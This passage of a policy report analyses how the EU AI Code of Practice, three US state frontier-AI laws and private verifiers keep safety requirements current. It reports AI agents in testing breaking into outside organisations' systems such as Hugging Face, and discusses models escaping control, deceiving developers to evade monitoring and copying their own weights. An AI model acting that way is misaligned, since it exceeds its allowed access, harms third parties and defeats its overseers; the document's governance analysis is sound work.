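Some parts of the chapter stay fixed. Signatories must protect their models against attackers outside governments, and the glossary describes such an attack as comparable to the work of about ten experienced professionals over several months, with a budget of up to €1 million. That description will go out of date if AI lets the same ten people do the work of fifty. Signatories must also plan for "other expected threat actors", so the fixed figure is a minimum. An exemption from the security duties, however, adjusts automatically. It covers any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download, so it extends to stronger models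 as open ones improve.

### A new cyber capability in month three

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 1 March 2027, having concluded in its Model Report that the model cannot break into well-defended company networks. On 1 June, an outside evaluator shows that the model can do this if it has much more time for each attempt than the pre-release tests allowed.

The finding gives the company reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation no longer holds, so it has to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report. If the model has reached a higher risk tier, the company needs the safeguards that its framework lists for that tier. Measure 4.2 allows it to continue only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to take steps such as restricting access or withdrawing the model, and it has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

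| Event | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It learns of the new capability on 1 June | Repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report | "Within a reasonable amount of time" |
| It approves the updated report | Give the AI Office access to it | Five business days after approval |
| It has grounds to think its framework is inadequate | Assess the framework, then update it with a changelog | The update must follow "without undue delay" |
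| It approves the new framework | Give the AI Office access to it | Five business days after approval |
| Someone uses the model in a serious cyberattack | Send a first incident report | Five days after learning of the model's role |
| Six months pass after release | Send an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | 1 September 2027 |
| Twelve months pass after release | Assess the framework, even if nothing else has happened | 1 March 2028 |

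The five-day deadline for reports and frameworks starts only when the signatory approves the new document, and the signatory decides how long the work before that takes. It could take much longer than the three weeks a careful signatory might need and still argue that the time was reasonable. The incident deadline is firmer because it starts when the signatory learns of its model's involvement in an incident. The signatory must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

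If the company had instead created the capability itself, for instance by giving the model a new tool, it would have to finish the assessment and update the report before making the change available. This is the strictest timing rule in the example, and it works only if the company recognises beforehand that the change is material.

The evaluator could normally publish by mid-July, which could put pressure on a slow company. But the code allows a longer delay if publication would materially increase the risk, and publishing a detailed account of how to break into networks probably would.

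### Interpretation by the AI Office

The AI Office can also change what the code requires in practice by issuing guidance on how to interpret it. Signatories agree in the recitals to read the safety chapter according to the office's guidance and in light of the chapter's purpose. New guidance needs no new signatures, so it can take effect much faster than a new version of the code.

Signatories do part of this work in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to Digital Magazin, a German online magazine, the taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, and the AI Office published a report on 3 August. The office explained that analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5 and feed into the risk assessment. Digital Magazin presents this as a new obligation, but the word "can" does not make the analysis mandatory, and the measure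 already listed user feedback and privacy-preserving logs as example methods.

The meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses, which some developers include in their frameworks. Such a clause lets a company release a riskier model if competitors have already released comparable ones, on the theory that one more adds little danger. If companies used these clauses freely, the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone. The AI Office said companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It had not yet settled how to judge whether a competitor's model is as dangerous as claimed.

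Seventeen days from meeting to published report is very fast compared with the other instruments, but not all interpretation is published this quickly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. It explains Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, with a detailed checklist, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

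The AI Office can interpret the code only within the limits of its wording. It could announce at any time that state-of-the-art cyber evaluations now include attempts lasting several days, but it could not use guidance to shorten the 12-month interval for framework assessments.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, it relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and these remain its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office can now also demand information and order a provider to reduce a risk. A regulation on how it conducts evaluations and fine proceedings followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

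The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, though sources disagree on the day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which looks too late because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests.

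One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

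Over the summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the companies then voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found the documents insufficient. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss the loss of control over models.

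On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

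By late November, the Commission appeared not to have ordered a formal evaluation or imposed a fine under these rules. It sent its first letters quickly, about three weeks after gaining the power to do so, but it sent detailed questions about the summer's incidents more than three months after the companies had first reported them. The code's short reporting deadlines mean the AI Office learns of problems early, but they don't speed up its response.

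### Who decides what is state of the art

Critics can fairly object that the supervised companies set much of the standard themselves, because the code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever methods providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" is a more demanding term that means the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, so a better test from a university or government institute could raise the requirement before any company adopted it.

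The code requires evaluations, risk modelling and the framework itself to be state-of-the-art, but safety mitigations, the measures that make a released model less dangerous, only have to be "appropriate". The glossary allows best practice to count as appropriate, although the recitals say that appropriate measures will often require the state of the art. The industry's own consensus may therefore be enough for some of the most important safeguards.

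A state-of-the-art method also doesn't guarantee a safe result. Like the draft European standard on risk management, Measure 4.1 lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, although signatories must justify theirs and include a safety margin. If every developer tolerated too much risk, they could all use excellent tests and still release dangerous models.

Others can check the decisions companies make under the code. A signatory must give its reasons for choosing a method if the AI Office asks, outside evaluators can publish contrary findings, and the Commission can test a model itself. But these checks depend on someone using them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build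 the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Meanwhile, MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies want industry-led safety standards.

The code can adapt quickly largely because developers assess themselves, so a developer can revise its framework in weeks without waiting for a committee. Self-assessment will keep requirements current only if the AI Office regularly challenges the results.

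### The AI Office's staff

The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said there were too few of them and urgent deadlines took up all their time. It was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI and work out what new developments meant for the office, so they recommended a separate foresight unit. They also urged the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which sought out candidates directly, hired faster and paid technical staff far more than is usual in government.

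A year later, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That seems to be well under half the number the chairs asked for, though the categories may not match exactly.

The AI Office's workload will grow with the number of covered models. If ten providers each had one leading model and updated its report every six months, the office would receive 20 updated reports a year, plus reports on new models, incident reports and updated frameworks. Each Model Report contains all the relevant evaluation results, samples of the model's output and a detailed argument for release. Staff could have time to read them all but not to check whether the arguments are right.

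The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how the Scientific Panel supports enforcement and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, another of the chairs' requests. In November it presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so somebody there now does at least part of the foresight work. But most of the Scientific Panel's experts have university jobs and can't replace permanent staff who follow the same companies every week.

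Under the code, signatories run the tests and organise the evidence in a common format, which is less work for the AI Office than designing separate requirements for each company. This helps most with honest and competent developers. A company that hides a problem takes much more effort to supervise, and with 40 people the AI Office could probably pursue only a few such cases at once.

### Models used only inside a company

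Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market. Developers often use their newest models internally before releasing them, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release. If he is right, most of its duties may not apply during some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

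The Commission disagrees in part. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official says that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they never release it.

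The official's reading would let the Commission investigate an escape, but it is a poor basis for preventing one. If the duties begin only when a model gets out, the rules do not require the developer to test its containment beforehand. The opposite reading would apply every duty to every experimental model, but that would burden research that may never lead to a product. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Only the EU's courts can settle that question for good.

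The code goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. Signatories agree to manage risk over a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release, and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. They also agree to guard against the model itself as a possible insider threat, for example if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so they have accepted these commitments however the courts interpret the Act. If a court adopted the narrow reading, however, the Commission would have little power to enforce the commitments on internal models, and either company could withdraw.

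The code doesn't require signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report until they put the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the office has to rely on less direct information. Reports on released models must outline the developer's plans for the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ, and the developer's framework must forecast when its models will reach the next risk tier. The AI Office could learn from these documents that a more dangerous model is coming, but they would not contain the test results it needs to judge whether the company can safely use that model before release.

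## Safety frameworks written by developers and made binding by state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Unlike the EU's code of practice, which a company can withdraw from at any time, these requirements are mandatory. In each state, the attorney general can sue a developer that violates its own framework. A framework with this legal status is called a binding framework.

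The laws leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, so a company can add or remove a test in its framework within a week, without action by a legislature, agency or committee. If its engineers find a better way to test for dangerous cyber skills, for example, the company can add that test to its framework, and the state can then enforce it.

### What a framework has to contain

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, and the other two laws repeat most of its wording. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law requires developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to write a safety framework for catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion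 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A framework must cover ten subjects. It must explain how the company sets and tests the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards apply at those thresholds, and how the company reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The other seven subjects are outside assessors, recognised standards, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, the risks of internal use, and updates to the framework.

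The law requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. One company could promise that outside experts will test every model for two weeks, and another could promise to consult them where useful. Both would meet the requirement, and each would then have to keep its own promise.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If a company revises its framework only at this review, using evidence that is a month old, that evidence would be at most 13 months old by the next revision. With a doubling time of four months, METR's time horizon would have grown about tenfold in those 13 months, compared with 300-fold for a rule with a latency of nine months and a two-year review interval. A company can also decide at its review that nothing needs to change, so the law doesn't guarantee any new content.

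### How the three laws differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the developer describes | How it "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
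| Material change | Publish and justify within 30 days | Publish and justify within 30 days | Publish and justify within 30 days |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
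| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| A federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment replaced the original article with one modelled closely on SB 53 and moved the effective date from 90 days after signature to 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The current statute gives the same date (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

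Illinois legislated much faster. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate took up SB 315 again on 7 May 2026, after more than a year without action. By 29 May the bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protection and a registration duty start in January 2027, and the requirements for frameworks and audits start in January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing.

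The delay does less harm than it would with a fixed requirement, because a framework that a company writes in 2028 can account for that year's models. The delay matters more for the audits, which no other state requires. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, included a section on third-party audits in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and SB 53 left audits out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The first mandatory audits will come about four years after a legislature first considered them.

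Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audits as part of a broader move from self-reporting to independent verification. As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and bars it from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance with the law and with the company's own framework, so an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a very weak framework.

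In New York, an office inside the Department of Financial Services can write rules. It may add reporting and publication requirements and require companies to send it their frameworks. California and Illinois would generally need to pass another act to add a comparable reporting duty. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the administrative costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and contains no safety information.

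Lawyers disagree on whether the result is one standard or several. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard. The framework duties are similar enough that one document could satisfy all three laws, which supports the second view. But this similarity makes the law harder to keep current, because three legislatures would have to correct a mistake in a shared definition.

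### Which incidents a developer must report

One such definition, that of a "critical safety incident", already looks too narrow. It covers four kinds of event. The first three are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

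Nobody is known to have died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so a duty to report would have depended on the fourth kind of reportable incident. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely found a gap in its security, and whether the break-in showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The law gives the state poor early warning if the duty to report one of the most serious incidents so far is open to such arguments.

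OpenAI, which opposed California's legislation in 2024, has since asked the state to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a company post from the summer that proposes compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A company can add such monitoring to its own framework in a day, but making it compulsory for competitors requires an amendment to the law, which would probably not apply before 2028. New York's office may be able to require reports of such incidents sooner by regulation.

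Binding frameworks therefore shorten the delay only for the part of the law that developers write. The definitions, the deadlines and the list of ten subjects are ordinary statutory text and go out of date as other statutes do.

### When a federal standard counts instead

All three laws let a developer comply by following a federal standard. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. The responsible state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it intends to follow the designated federal text, complying with that text counts as complying with state law, and breaching it is a breach of state law. New York still requires a copy of each report.

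Illinois applies the idea to its whole Act, so a qualifying federal standard could also replace the framework duty. Its conditions are stricter, since the standard must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require independent audits at least as demanding as Illinois's own.

The states have little to designate so far. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes congressional proposals for compulsory audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, none of which had become law by late November 2026. If a federal agency issues suitable guidance, these clauses could shorten the delay, because each quick revision of the guidance could apply in three states at once. The states have some protection if the agency weakens the guidance. California and New York must withdraw the designation once the federal text no longer meets the conditions, and Illinois must update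 its own guidance.

Congress could also override the states. A discussion draft published in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would turn the state model into a national one while blocking certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and to a contract between a developer and a federal agency where it strictly conflicts with that contract.

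### A safeguard removed a week before release

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three laws apply, a developer's published framework promises that outside experts will spend two weeks trying to defeat a model's protections against biological misuse before any release. The developer is behind schedule, so it deletes the promise on 3 March and releases the model on 10 March.

None of the laws forbids the deletion. The company does not need an official's approval, and it does not have to wait or show that the new version is as safe as the old one. The framework may contain its own procedure for changes, such as a board vote, since updating is one of the ten subjects. Skipping that procedure would break the law, but the company decides how demanding the procedure is.

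The laws don't define a "material modification", but this deletion would almost certainly be one, so the company must publish the new framework and a justification by 2 April, 23 days after the release. The laws set no standard for the justification, so it would apparently be enough for the company to say that the tests would have delayed its launch, provided that was true.

The release also creates an earlier deadline, because the company must publish a transparency report by 10 March. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under its framework. A careful reader could learn from it that outsiders had done little or nothing. All three laws prohibit materially misleading statements, and a statement that the company had followed its framework could be one if its website still showed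 the old framework that day. A cautious company would therefore publish the new framework together with the model.

If the company released the model on 10 March without the tests and deleted the promise a week later, it would have violated the framework in force at release, and each attorney general could seek a penalty. By deleting the promise first, it can release the same untested model without that violation.

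The statutes don't settle which version of the framework binds the company between 3 March and publication. The 30-day allowance suggests that a change can take effect before anyone outside the company has seen it. But a court might hold that the published version binds until the company publishes a new one, because the company must comply with the same framework it publishes.

| | What the law adds in this example | What it leaves open |
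|---|---|---|
| California | Safety staff may report a substantial danger to the attorney general, even if the deletion was lawful | Whether anyone in the state government examines the change |
| New York | The new text must still describe "in detail" how the company handles outside testing; the office could require companies to send in revised frameworks | Whether the office could shorten the 30 days by regulation; the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section |
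| Illinois | Whistleblower protection like California's; an auditor can check whether the deletion really came before the release | Whether the weaker framework is safe enough, which lies outside the audit |

The Illinois auditor could determine the dates from internal documents, and a company that had backdated its decision would be in serious trouble. But the audit is annual, so the public might not see the findings until a year after the release, by which time the company may have replaced the model. If the company has also signed the EU's code, it would have to tell the AI Office about the change within five days, weeks before the American deadline.

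### Arguments for binding frameworks

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report on the three laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The slow progress of the European standards supports this view.

The laws also change what a company must do to depart from its safety framework. Before 2026, a developer in California could ignore its voluntary framework, and outsiders might never have known. It now has to amend the framework first and explain the change publicly, or risk a penalty. The companies most affected are probably those that had published little. California's legislature found that the major developers already had frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

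Because every framework has to cover the same ten subjects, outsiders can compare how companies deal with, for example, the theft of model weights. However, the laws don't standardise the measures, so if one company defines its threshold by a benchmark score and another by the opinion of a panel, a reader cannot tell which is stricter. Illinois requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which doesn't make them easier to compare, although it does help outsiders collect them.

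The argument that these laws can serve as a source of evidence comes mainly from *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve other writers (2026). It presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can later write firmer rules based on what they have learned. One of the writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so the report draws on unusually close knowledge of both sides but is not wholly detached from either.

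The evidence is arriving slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect, and the summary will be anonymised and aggregated. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. Companies publish a transparency report with every release, but their summaries of risks from internal use, which they normally send to the state every three months, stay confidential. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

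Even so, other governments are copying the approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Lower promises and vaguer ones

Critics can answer that a requirement hardly constrains a company that writes it for itself. Because the laws set no minimum standard for frameworks, a developer under pressure from a competitor can lower its own standard, and the state will then enforce the lower one. Publicity may restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but it works less well if several competitors weaken their frameworks at about the same time, since each can cite the others to justify its own change.

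Making frameworks enforceable also gives companies a reason to write them vaguely. A company that promises "at least 200 hours of testing by outside experts" and stops after 150 has broken its promise and can be fined up to $1 million in California. If it had promised only "appropriate external testing", 150 hours would probably have been enough. A lawyer reviewing the draft would recommend the vaguer wording, although the specific wording tells the public far more. For the same reason, a company may adopt a useful new safeguard but leave it out of the framework, so that it can drop the safeguard later without a public explanation. The state could then enforce only the published text, which would be less strict than what the company actually does.

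Several things work against this incentive. New York requires a description "in detail", and all three laws penalise a failure to publish a "compliant document", so an attorney general could argue that an empty phrase doesn't count as a description. A company that replaces 200 hours of testing with "appropriate" testing has probably made a material modification, which it must justify. Companies that signed the EU's code must define their risk tiers by measurable capabilities anyway, and would find it awkward to publish something much vaguer in America. The penalties are also small. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that the framework duty covers. However, the laws don't specify how to count violations, and a court that counted each day or each model separately could reach a much larger sum.

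Small penalties give companies less reason to comply with their frameworks, but higher penalties would make them promise less and give them more reason to be vague. A state could avoid this trade-off by specifying how exact a framework must be. For example, it could require a number and a named test for each threshold but let the company choose both. Ziosi and colleagues list the proper level of detail among the choices California still faces as it implements the law.

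The incentive argument is a prediction, and testing it would require comparing a company's frameworks from before and after January 2026, clause by clause. Companies have begun to write with the laws in mind. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which endorsed SB 315, released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three laws on the day the bill passed the Illinois House. A document drafted to satisfy a statute could be more complete than a voluntary policy, because it has to cover every subject the statute lists, but it could also be more guarded. OpenAI's support for the bill is consistent with either possibility, since a company has little reason to oppose a law that lets it choose its own obligations.

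### California's case against OpenAI

The largest state action over frontier AI safety so far does not seem to depend on a safety framework. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, and both grounds are much older than SB 53. By early December, California appeared to have collected no penalties under SB 53.

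SB 53 would be an awkward basis for this complaint. It requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to follow that description, but it does not require a secure test environment. The state would therefore have to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke, which would be difficult if the promise was vague. Even if the state won, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. Under the older law, the state can argue that the conduct was unacceptable whatever the company had written.

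The three AI laws leave such claims intact, because they add to a developer's other legal duties without replacing them. "Unfair" sets an open-ended duty of the kind Dickinson and Frazier prefer, which a judge can apply to a rogue AI agent without new legislation. The state filed its case about four months after the attack, faster than any legislature could have written a rule on test environments. But a judgment could take years, and until then other developers will have to guess what the older law requires of their tests.

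## Private verifiers and evaluators as a faster source of requirements

A developer can update its own binding framework within days, but it can weaken the framework just as fast. A regulatory market would keep the speed but have someone other than the developer write the requirements. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments license private regulators, which would set the detailed requirements and sell their services to developers. Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would check.

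### How a regulatory market works

In Clark and Hadfield's model, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, and requires each developer to hire one. The regulators compete on price, convenience and cheaper ways of reaching the outcome. They do not compete on how safe their clients are, because the government sets the required level of safety for all of them.

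Suppose that in March researchers publish a better test for dangerous cyber skills. A private regulator, or verifier, could add the test to its standard in April and in May refuse to certify a model that fails it.

| Step | Who acts | Effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Government | None, because officials still have to set the outcome and the licensing criteria by an ordinary procedure |
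| Standard | Verifier | Cuts drafting and adoption from years to weeks |
| Audit | Verifier | Helps someone outside the company notice new capabilities sooner |
| Certificate | Verifier | Lets a new requirement apply at the next certification, without a separate start date |
| Loss of licence | Government | Limits how long a verifier can go on using weak or outdated tests |

The government's steps can still be slow. If officials reviewed licences only every three years, a verifier could keep using outdated tests to certify models between reviews. In three years, METR's time horizon would grow about 500-fold if it doubled every four months.

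Officials also need a way to tell good verifiers from bad ones. For self-driving cars, they can compare the accident rates of each verifier's clients. But if the required outcome is that no model causes a catastrophe, a careless verifier has the same perfect record as a careful one until the first catastrophe. The government would therefore have to retest some models itself, which takes the technical staff it hoped to do without. Hadfield and Clark (2023) concede in *Regulatory Markets* that the approach will not work in all circumstances, but they want governments to add it to their options quickly.

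### California's verifiers and auditors

California came close to creating such a market. An early version of SB 813 would have required the attorney general to designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met the bodies' requirements. Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version reduced the defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut, and the legislature then dropped the presumption. By January 2026 the bill proposed a new state commission to designate the verifiers, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the organisation Fathom as the bill's sponsor. The final law also omits the commission.

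California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations". Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply if they audit AI systems for others. Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. Verifiers may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

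The agency must review its criteria "regularly" and revise them "as appropriate", with no fixed interval. Verifiers can apparently change their own methods without asking first and must report on them only once a year, so this part of the law could keep up with new models. But it will start slowly, because the agency can't designate verifiers until it has set the criteria, and the deadline for those is almost 16 months after the signing. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 16-fold between the signing and the deadline.

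A developer gains very little by hiring a verifier. SB 813 creates no certificate, requires no developer to undergo an audit and makes clear that the state does not endorse any model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. California has therefore set up the supply side of a regulatory market without requiring developers to use it. Illinois' audit duty, which starts in 2028, may create more demand for verifiers than California's law does.

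The companion law regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. Registered auditors may not have a financial interest in the client, audit their own work, or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client during the previous 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for a violation, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem.

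An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could join the client the week after it ends. The final law therefore does little to stop the prospect of a well-paid job from making auditors lenient.

AB 1405 could also bring back some of the delay that private verifiers are supposed to avoid. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. Few exist for frontier models, so auditors will at first be free to use new methods. Once a standards body publishes a suitable standard, an auditor with a better test may have to show that the test fits a document that took several years to write. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill for nearly the opposite reason. Its witness told legislators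 that a register of auditors was premature while there were no objective standards for judging them, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Associated Press reports describe as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

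Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of expertise and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its argument. If a company starts using a model internally on 1 March and releases it on 1 June, a tester who gets access two weeks before release cannot notice a new cyber skill until mid-May, when the company has already used the model for 11 weeks. An embedded evaluator could notice it in March.

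Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons.

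OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six weeks, starting in early December |
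| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, selected safety tests and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

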